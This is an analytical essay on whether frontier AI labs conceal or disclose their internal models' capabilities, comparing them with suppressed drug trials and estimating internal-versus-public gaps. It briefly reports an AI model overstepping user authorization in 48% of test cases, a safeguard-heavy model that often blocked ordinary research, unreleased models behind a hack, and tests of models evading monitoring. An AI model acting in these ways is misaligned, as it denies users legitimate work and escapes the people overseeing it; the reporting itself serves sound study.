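Reporting of negative antidepressant trials improved after the rules came in, but it is hard to say how much the rules helped, because lawsuits and critical studies were also making it riskier to withhold results during those years. Turner and colleagues thought that the rules had played a major role but that reporting might have improved substantially without them. Registers also can't stop journals from preferring positive results. More than 300 journals now offer to accept a study based on its question and methods, before its results exist, but few major medical journals do.

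### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug companies mostly hid failures. A marked rise in what an AI model can do is usually a success for its maker, so the closest equivalent in medicine is a positive trial, and journals published 52 of the 53 positive trials in the two antidepressant studies. On its own, this evidence would suggest that AI labs announce their advances and keep quiet about their disappointments. Outsiders would then overestimate AI's abilities, whereas a warning would fail if they underestimated those abilities.

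A successful drug trial is a poor model for an AI advance. A drug company usually patents a drug before publishing the results, so rivals can read them but can't freely copy the drug. The company also needs positive results to get the drug approved. An AI lab, by contrast, can profit from a better model by using it internally, and may lose its lead if it explains what it has found.

The closest match to a suppressed trial is an unwelcome result from a *dangerous-capability test*, which checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. The match is imperfect because a high hacking score also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful, whereas SmithKline Beecham could not have used Study 377 to promote paroxetine. A test that shows a lab's safeguards failing is closer to the paroxetine case, since it reveals a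 hazard without making the model more appealing to customers or investors.

Among drug companies' older antidepressant trials, journals accurately reported 37 of the 38 positive ones but only 3 of the 36 others. If AI labs got equal numbers of reassuring and alarming safety results and published them at those rates, outsiders would see about 12 reassuring results for every alarming one. Nobody has measured the real rates for AI.

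Nobody can currently measure how many results AI developers leave unreported, because no agency holds them all. Some developers now have legal duties to report on risks, but these require far less than the FDA, which demands every trial behind an application. The FDA can do this because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval, whereas a lab can use a model in its own research without anyone's permission. The paroxetine case shows why that control matters. SmithKline Beecham's team decided that the adolescent trials were too weak to support an application, yet doctors kept prescribing the drug to adolescents.

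AI tests are also harder to interpret than drug trials. A trial's designers fix the dose, the number of patients and the primary outcome in advance. AI researchers can try many instructions, tools and time limits, and a model that fails under one set-up may succeed under another. A lab that wanted a reassuring result could get one without falsifying anything, by making little effort to find a set-up in which the model succeeds. Even a full set of scores would mislead outsiders unless the lab also described how it ran each test.

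Late disclosure is also less useful in AI than in medicine. The 2015 reanalysis of Study 329 could still help doctors because paroxetine had not changed since 1994. An AI lab may replace its best model within months, so a test result released years later may come too late to help anyone decide whether to take precautions.

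## Whether frontier AI labs have the same incentives

Frontier AI labs have good reasons to hide how they build their models and to publicize what those models can do, and so far they have mostly done both. It is harder to predict whether a lab will disclose the capabilities of a model it values mainly for speeding up its own research, because rivals would want that information but no customer would need it.

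### What researchers expected

The fullest account of how researchers weigh these incentives is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the interview study whose forecasts appeared earlier. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

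Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected them to release such models, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting labs to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research models for internal use.

The paper does not reconcile the two figures. The abstract's wording is looser, since a lab could keep more of its models internal and still release some. But ten and six add up to only 16, so the 17 must include at least one person who gave no clear answer or expected public release. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure to quote.

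Field and colleagues also counted how many interviews raised each reason:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labs keep the models internal | Protecting a competitive advantage | 12 |
| | Limited computing power | 10 |
| | Security, and stopping capabilities from spreading | 6 |
| Labs release the models | Need for investment and revenue | 10 |
| | Government intervention | 7 |
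| | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | Customers in other fields would find valuable uses | 4 |
| | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

These numbers show how often a reason came up, not how many people found it decisive. The sample wasn't random, and one researcher devised the categories alone.

The question was also about release, not disclosure. Participants who expected a lab to keep a model internal may still have expected the lab to announce it, and most did not mean that the lab would hide it from the government. Some of the reasons in the table apply only to release. For example, a shortage of computers may stop a lab from serving a model to millions of customers, but not from telling them it exists.

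### What a lab loses by opening up

On 5 September 2026, two days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, the manager of its coding product Codex, wrote in a post that the model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that the company had moved some of its plans forward by six months. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026) reproduced the post in *Living One Model Ahead*.

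Outsiders can't check this claim, and it makes a product that Sottiaux's company was selling look good. But the advantage he described came from exclusive use of Astra, not from secrecy. On 1 September, before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Rivals then knew about Astra but still could not use it.

A release gives rivals much more to work with than an announcement. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, describes a cycle in which one lab releases an impressive model and the others work out what is new in it and reproduce it. It estimates that the time openly downloadable models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. If rivals can only start copying a model once it is released, and they catch up faster each time, a lab gains more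 by delaying the release.

Rivals can also use *distillation*, training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model, so it gives a lab a reason to withhold the model but little reason to hide that it exists. A lab can also sell to the public while refusing particular competitors. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models while the coding start-up was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. But rivals can be good customers. Liberty notes that Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

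Computing power is scarce enough that labs have to choose between using it to serve customers and using it for research. One participant told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that were right, a lab would lose money by renting out that computing for less than ten times its cost. Labs already use a lot of their own product. According to Liberty, by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. Stix and colleagues think that income from selling access could become small compared with what a lab would gain by expanding from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

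The risk of theft gives labs some reason to hide a model's existence as well as guard it, because announcing a model they cannot fully protect shows attackers what is worth stealing. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google has described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as matching the second of five levels in a framework from the research organization RAND. The fifth level is meant to keep out the world's most capable attackers.

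Fear of regulation and public alarm bears most directly on what a lab discloses. AI Frontiers compares AI with nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules so strict that construction of new US plants stalled until 2013. A lab that expected similar rules would want to keep alarming results to itself.

Yet labs have published alarming results. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Interview participants mostly brought up governments as a force against hoarding, and one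 predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that tried it.

### What a lab gains by opening up

Labs need very large amounts of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, but had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. The remaining money would cover about a sixth of that, so Anthropic will need customers, investors or both for years.

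A lab must release a model to earn revenue from customers, but it can raise money from investors by telling them about its advances. A private company can do this confidentially. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without releasing anything. As in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model, a company that can brief investors privately has less reason to disclose its advances publicly.

A stock market listing makes this harder. US rules generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected investors before it tells everyone else. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic warns in it that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential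 risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Those pages reveal less than their number suggests, because companies list every risk they can think of, mostly in general terms, to help protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also took Anthropic's core business plan to be using AI to build better AI. Investors can therefore learn that internal models are central to Anthropic's future, but US law does not require a listed company to announce every important development, as long as what it publishes is not misleading.

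Labs also compete for staff, and researchers like to work where exciting things are visibly happening, so labs have a reason to publicize achievements they don't plan to sell. On 8 September 2026, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it had used a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so customers who had just started using Astra learned that the company already had a better model.

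Disclosing a dangerous capability can bring a lab prestige. When Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too risky to release, the company was valued at around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual stance that could benefit the company in the long run. OpenAI took a similar stance in 2019, when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2.

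Some secrets get out even when managers want to keep them. California, where most of the leading US labs are based, does not enforce noncompete clauses, so a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join another. Trade-secret law forbids her to take documents, but she will still remember which approaches failed. Secrets also get out by accident. Anthropic left draft blog posts about Mythos in a publicly accessible data store, and outsiders first learned of it when Fortune reported on the drafts, weeks before the company's announcement.

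### What labs have published since 2023

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. The company's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out both, along with the hardware, the training method and the amount of computing used. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time.

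That division persists in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and risks. Of its more than 70 pages, about one covers the data and training, and less than one covers how OpenAI used Astra internally. Most of the rest describes how the model behaves in tests, including tests of whether it deceives users or evades monitoring.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said it had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rivals'. The rules could therefore hold back evidence of both advances and problems.

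Labs have sometimes released a model before disclosing what they knew about its risks. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. During those weeks outsiders, like the buyers in Dye's model, could not tell whether Google had tested Gemini for safety.

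Bad news may be easiest to publish once a company has fixed the problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a very hard task will go beyond what its users have authorized. Astra never did, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time with its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI built the test after a real incident, so it may not have had the 48% figure any earlier, but the figure was better publicity alongside Astra's zero than it would have been alone.

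### Could a lab keep a major advance secret for long?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI labs to try to conceal their advances. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that labs were already announcing new capabilities three to nine months after first reaching them. He expected them to wait longer to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

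Kokotajlo argued that the company's leaders would want secrecy because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up, and being shut down. They would also find secrecy easier than before, because labs are dividing their staff into separate groups for security and AI that does research reduces the number of people who need to know. He thought only a few dozen people might end up judging whether the new system was safe. He also expected the leaders to tell the White House, because a president who already supported the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to investigate.

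*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a company could hide an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast. The essay argues that AI workers would keep secrets better than people, because the company could record everything they wrote and erase their memories, and they could never leave for a rival. A small team of scientists could direct thousands of them, while other AI systems watched the remaining staff for signs of leaking. The secret might only have to last a few months. Even so, the author thought a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

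One reply is that no lab can afford to hold back. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. The essay's rough estimate was that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, with a plausible range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion in October 2026 exceeded the top of the narrower range. Its computing commitments were much larger, so the company couldn't stop selling altogether, but it could sell weaker models and keep the best one for itself.

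Keeping a model in-house might even be good business. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argued that the right strategy depends on the size of a lab's lead. A lab far ahead can charge a high price for access to its model, but one only slightly ahead can't, and may do better by using the model itself to build products that competitors can't match. The article acknowledged that this would probably wreck the revenue labs earn from companies that build on their models, just as the labs were preparing to go public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had rejected the idea that week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He and Sottiaux can both be right, since a lab can eventually release every model and still profit from using each one first.

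Another reply is that secrecy is pointless because foreign intelligence agencies would find out anyway. Kokotajlo agrees that China's government would probably find out, but he concludes that secrecy would leave the public ignorant without slowing the rival it is meant to stop. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project, for example, while most of Congress did not know about it. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder, but he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can.

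The best-supported reply is that labs have so far tended to boast. Even by the essay's account, labs had rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, because founders enjoy launching things and labs need to hire and raise money. The announcements of summer 2026 fit that account, since Anthropic and OpenAI both revealed models stronger than any they were selling. But each of these motives could weaken. A company whose research is mostly automated has less need to recruit, and one with $131 billion has less immediate need to impress investors. The record of boasting also has the same gap as the list of historical secrets, because it contains only the advances that labs chose to mention.

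An employee who raised the alarm might not be believed. In the essay's hypothetical example, a researcher posts that the intelligence explosion has begun and that the company's AI is massively speeding up research. Readers have seen many such posts and would probably dismiss it as hype. Commenters on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or many internal messages. One added that a lab could protect a real secret by regularly arranging fake leaks, though nobody has shown that any lab has done so.

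### Boasting and selective scores

Exaggeration and concealment mislead outsiders about AI progress in opposite directions, but the errors do not cancel out. A lab can oversell the product it has just launched while keeping quiet about the model its researchers are using, and outsiders would then overestimate the product and underestimate the model.

Some boasts can't be tested. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with those words when the company launched Astra. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People can disagree about what counts as "most" and "outperform", so Brockman's claim is closer to the doctor's boast in Grossman's example than to the weight of a diamond. Some of the more sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues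 pointed out that labs are rewarded for promising too much because they answer to investors rather than to reviewers.

A benchmark score is easier to check, and labs' published scores seem to be accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with its own results for the same models. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch's and two were lower. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and chance could explain every gap. The comparison covered one model per developer and had a margin of error of roughly four to six points, so it would have missed small exaggerations, but it rules out large ones on that test.

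Accurate scores do not reveal whether a lab chose flattering tests. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of beating the other on any of 20 benchmarks. Each will win about ten. If one developer publishes only its model's wins, every score will be true, but readers will think the model is better at everything. Turner's team found that some articles on antidepressant trials similarly replaced the planned measure with a more favourable one.

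Labs can also choose among versions of a model. Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a popular ranking site before launching its Llama 4 models. The site let some developers do this without publishing every result, though its operators disputed parts of the study. Picking the best of 27 results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

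Emphasis can also mislead readers, though more mildly than concealment. OpenAI's announcement of Astra opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Further down, in a passage about how much faster the model has become, it reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software. OpenAI hid nothing here, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think Astra had little room left to improve.

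Selective reporting does the most harm to people who rely on public milestones when it involves tests of dangerous capabilities. A company that publishes its best results on mathematics misleads customers a little. If it published only its most reassuring results on hacking or deception, outsiders would think they had more time to prepare than they do. No study has yet compared the safety tests that labs run with the ones they publish.

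### Where labs resemble other industries

Labs treat their training methods much as the surveyed R&D managers said they treated new processes, and for the same reasons. They treat finished models more like Ford treated its assembly line, showing them off without fully explaining them. But Ford could let journalists in because a rival still had to build a factory, whereas a competing lab already has the computers it needs to try a new training method. Labs therefore have more to lose than Ford did from explaining their methods, and about as much to gain from showing the results.

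Unlike the intelligence agencies that kept the longest historical secrets, most labs have customers, investors and employees who change jobs, all of which make it harder to conceal advances for long. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so it is closer to an intelligence agency in this respect. A larger lab would also become more like one if it depended more on its own AI workers and less on sales.

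The surveys contain no close parallel to a model that helps to build its successor. A better casting method makes pumps cheaper, but it does not help to develop the next casting method. Liberty asked whether a lab's private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". If an internal model lets a lab do six months of research in four, the lab gains two months on rivals working at the old pace. Its lead then grows unless departing staff, leaks and released models save those rivals at least two months of work over the same period. If the lead does grow, the next internal model may widen it further.

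A lab in that position would have more to lose by disclosing a large advance than a small one, and under that condition a firm's best news can stay hidden. This would matter most for advances that speed up research itself. A lab can prove a theorem in public without helping its rivals much, but evidence of how it sped up its research may show them what to copy. Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of the strongest evidence from METR's assessment.

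## How far internal AI models have run ahead of public ones

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public could use it. Three years later, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for four months, and it was still not available to the public. Judged by scores, Anthropic's best internal models in 2026 were ahead of its public ones by roughly four months of progress at the industry's earlier pace, or a little over two months at the faster pace that METR has since estimated for Anthropic.

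### Measuring by date and by score

One way to measure the gap is the time between when most of a lab's staff can use a model and when the public can. This release lag differs from the disclosure lag, which ends when outsiders learn that the model exists.

People disagree about when the lag between internal and public models starts and ends. Buck and Anders put GPT-4's lag at about seven months in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They counted from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Counting from when staff had a finished model gives a lag closer to six months.

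When a lab first gives a model to a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, it is unclear when the gap between internal and public models ends. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the group that published Kokotajlo's essay on secrecy, counts only general release, on the grounds that limited access misses most of the benefits of public use. Some models are never released to the public. In 2025 AI Frontiers gave the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data for its own engineers.

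The other way is to compare capability on a single day, by subtracting the best public model's score from the best internal model's. A single benchmark makes a poor scale for this, because models soon get nearly every question right and further progress stops showing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by the count in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

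The index treats benchmarks like exam papers of different difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. Estimating all these numbers together makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both.

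Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months after GPT-5, scores five points higher.

Epoch AI can score only the models it can test. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, which also covers Anthropic's internal models.

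### Six models and their dates

The table lists six models for which at least some of the dates are public.

| Model | Inside the lab by | Outsiders learned of it | The public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023, as "Q*" | Rumours in November 2023, announcement in September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for months, OpenAI said |
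| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | Leak in March 2026, announcement in April | Not by late June 2026 |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026 | August 2026 | No plan to release it, as of August |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Before September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

Among models that have since been released, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had the longest lag between internal development and public release. Buck and Anders trace o1 to Q*, a project that existed at least ten months before the model's release. Journalists reported the name Q* in November 2023, but outsiders had little idea what the project could do.

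OpenAI disclosed and released GPT-4 on the same day, but in most newer cases disclosure and release happened at different times. AI Futures Notes dates the first internal version of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, so outsiders waited about six weeks for an announcement and more than four months for a general release. While they waited, Anthropic released the less capable Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but soon had to withdraw it for a time.

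Two of the lags could be much longer than shown in the table, because their start dates are only the latest possible ones. METR notes that Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, and Model 2 may have existed for some time by then. Astra has no clear public start date either. OpenAI's staff had probably used it for more than a few days before the launch, since Sottiaux credited it with moving some of the company's plans forward by six months.

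Labs don't choose all of these delays. According to AI Futures Notes, the US government held up GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

Part of the gap may also remain after a model is released. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, points out that outsiders may face safeguards, high prices and usage limits that a lab's own staff do not, and may be unable to train the model further for their own work. The essay expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One, at the research group Forethought, reported that Fable fairly often blocked ordinary strategy research. Benchmark scores for released models don't measure these differences in access.

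### A five-point gap at Anthropic

The only public calculation of the gap over time is in Brinton's November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*. It uses a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published the same month, which shows the AECI scores of the company's public and internal models and dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. Brinton compared the best internal score with the best public score on every day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points. The average was 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable, and 4.5 on another assumption.

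An average like this hides large swings. Suppose staff get a model on 1 March that is 8 points better than anything public, customers get it on 1 May, and nothing else changes until 1 July. The gap is 8 points for two months and zero for the next two, so the average is 4.

Dividing the gap in points by the pace of progress converts it to time. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gap represents 4.3 months of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the faster pace is 1.9 times 14, or 26.6 points a year, the same gap represents 2.3 months.

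Internal models were ahead of public ones by about as much progress as the industry used to make in four months. But if public models were also improving at the faster pace, they would reach the internal models' level in a little over two months.

The conversion is rough because ECI and AECI points may not be the same size. Anthropic picks its own tests, and no one has published a way to convert one scale into the other. If the leading models had been gaining 20 AECI points a year at the old pace, 5 points would equal three months of progress instead of four.

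Epoch AI's scores for public models offer a partial check. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 with an ECI score of 157.7, and Fable 5 twelve days later with a score of 162.5. Anthropic's best public score rose in under two weeks by about as much as the industry's top score usually rises in four months. Outsiders would expect to see a sudden jump when a lab releases a model its staff have had for a while. But the margins of error for the two scores just overlap, so the true jump may have been much smaller.

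Five points may also overstate the usual gap. Brinton's count starts when staff got an early version of Mythos, which was an unusually large advance, and the gap before that may have been smaller. The calculation leaves out other companies' products. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro in April with an ECI score of 161.7, so by then anyone could buy a model nearly as capable as Fable 5.

On the other hand, the chart counts a model from the day most employees could use it, and a smaller team would have had it earlier. Brinton also wanted to show that the gap was harmful, to support a proposal that labs use only publicly released models for their own research. But the calculation is simple enough for anyone to repeat from METR's chart.

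Public rankings understate the lead of any lab with a better model in-house. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 5 ECI points above Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data. If Anthropic had an unreleased model another 5 points ahead and Moonshot had nothing better than Kimi K3, the true lead was twice what the ranking showed. Moonshot may have had unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead of Kimi K3 those were.

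### Why the same delay hides more when progress is faster

The gap between a lab's internal and public models equals its pace of progress multiplied by its release lag. With a four-month lag, the gap is 4.7 points when progress is 14 points a year and 8.9 points when it is 26.6 points a year. If the pace doubles, the lab has to halve its release lag to keep the gap the same size.

*Model access for third-parties* shows how large the gap between internal and public models could become if progress kept accelerating. It uses projections of how much AI would speed up software research at three future dates to compare the best internal model with models three and six months older.

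| Projected date | Best internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times faster | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a constant three-month lag, the advantage of the lab's staff over outsiders would grow from 1.4 times to about 20 times. These figures come from a forecasting model and, according to the essay, probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders will mostly work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. Whatever the exact dates and multiples, a constant lag produces a growing advantage as long as each month brings a bigger proportional gain than the month before.

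Six weeks of silence about Mythos Preview hid less progress than the same delay would hide if research were moving several times faster. A rule that gave labs a fixed number of days to report a new model would therefore become weaker as research sped up.

### What insiders and observers estimate

Buck and Anders estimated how much an outsider would learn from a job at a frontier lab. Their median guess was that it would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and lab employees they asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers everything relevant to safety, including how labs train models to behave well, which Buck and Anders thought mattered more than early knowledge of capabilities. It assumes an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip, so most people are further behind.

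Buck and Anders thought competition was pushing labs to release models fairly soon after finishing them, and that OpenAI probably could no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months. But they expected the gap between internal and public models to grow if AI-driven research put one lab well ahead, since that lab would feel less pressure to release. Employees also learn little about rival labs and are sometimes surprised by their own. ChatGPT's success, for example, seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

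*Model access for third-parties* guessed that public models would probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. Kokotajlo had earlier guessed that labs announced new capabilities three to nine months after reaching them. Both guesses are broadly in line with the 2.3 to 4.3 months Brinton calculated, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brinton's figure is about the value of information, the paper's is about access and Kokotajlo's is about announcements.

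The most alarming account came in November 2026, when the sources for Mills's Axios report described Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models as "far more powerful" than their public ones. They said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One option was to sell outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics, instead of access to the models.

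More than two dozen sources across two companies are hard to dismiss as a single disgruntled group. But "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and people frightened of a model may describe it more dramatically than its test scores justify. The account could still be right even if the average gap was only 5 points up to September, because the labs may have built much stronger models in October and November.

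An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If labs slow their releases without slowing their training, the gap between internal and public models will widen, which is why AI Futures Notes recommends against delaying only public release.

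Predictions that releases would stop have been premature so far. In the summer of 2026, *Model access for third-parties* gave a chance of perhaps 10% that Mythos-level models would be the last generation widely available to the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September.

### Mathematical proofs from models nobody outside could use

Outsiders have some direct evidence of what unreleased models can do, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mills reported that an unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

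Proofs are an unusually good form of disclosure because mathematicians can check them line by line without access to the model that wrote them. But when a company claims that an internal model is good at persuasion or hacking, outsiders largely have to trust the company.

However, a proof shows only the minimum a model can do, and only in one field. Someone who read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would know that Anthropic had a model with extraordinary mathematical ability, but not whether the same model could run a research project or break into a bank. Nor would they know when the model became capable of the proof. The lab might have found out that week, or spent months choosing which problem to announce first.

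Accidents can also reveal what an internal model can do. Mills reported that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In such cases, outsiders learn of a dangerous capability after the model has used it against someone.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed how well its models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that all developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

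The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word or word fragment, averaged over the test text. A model that always gave the right answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions.

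OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training data. The table converts each loss listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of text.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
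| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", which it expects |

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a turning point in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old pace and about one at the new pace.

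Outsiders learned of this speed-up about nine months after it began, even though OpenAI had been selling some of the models involved. The true delay was longer, because METR's chart dates models by their release and OpenAI had to train them first. Public benchmarks showed little sign of such an abrupt change. Between December 2025 and the following spring and summer, OpenAI's models gained about 13 to 18 ECI points a year, depending on the versions compared, against a long-run average of 14.

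That mismatch is also a reason to be cautious about the loss figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, ECI scores rose by 27 points. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

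Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. OpenAI also began splitting text into longer pieces when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change may have made the slow years look slower than they were, but it would not explain a sharp fall two years later. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up is probably real.

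OpenAI's chart also includes an unnamed internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest public model at the time. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out when they calculated the speed-up, so the finding doesn't depend on it. Its place on the chart shows outsiders how far OpenAI's pretraining was ahead of its public models, but not what the finished model could do.

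Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Even if the numbers couldn't be compared across companies, each company's series would show whether its progress was speeding up.

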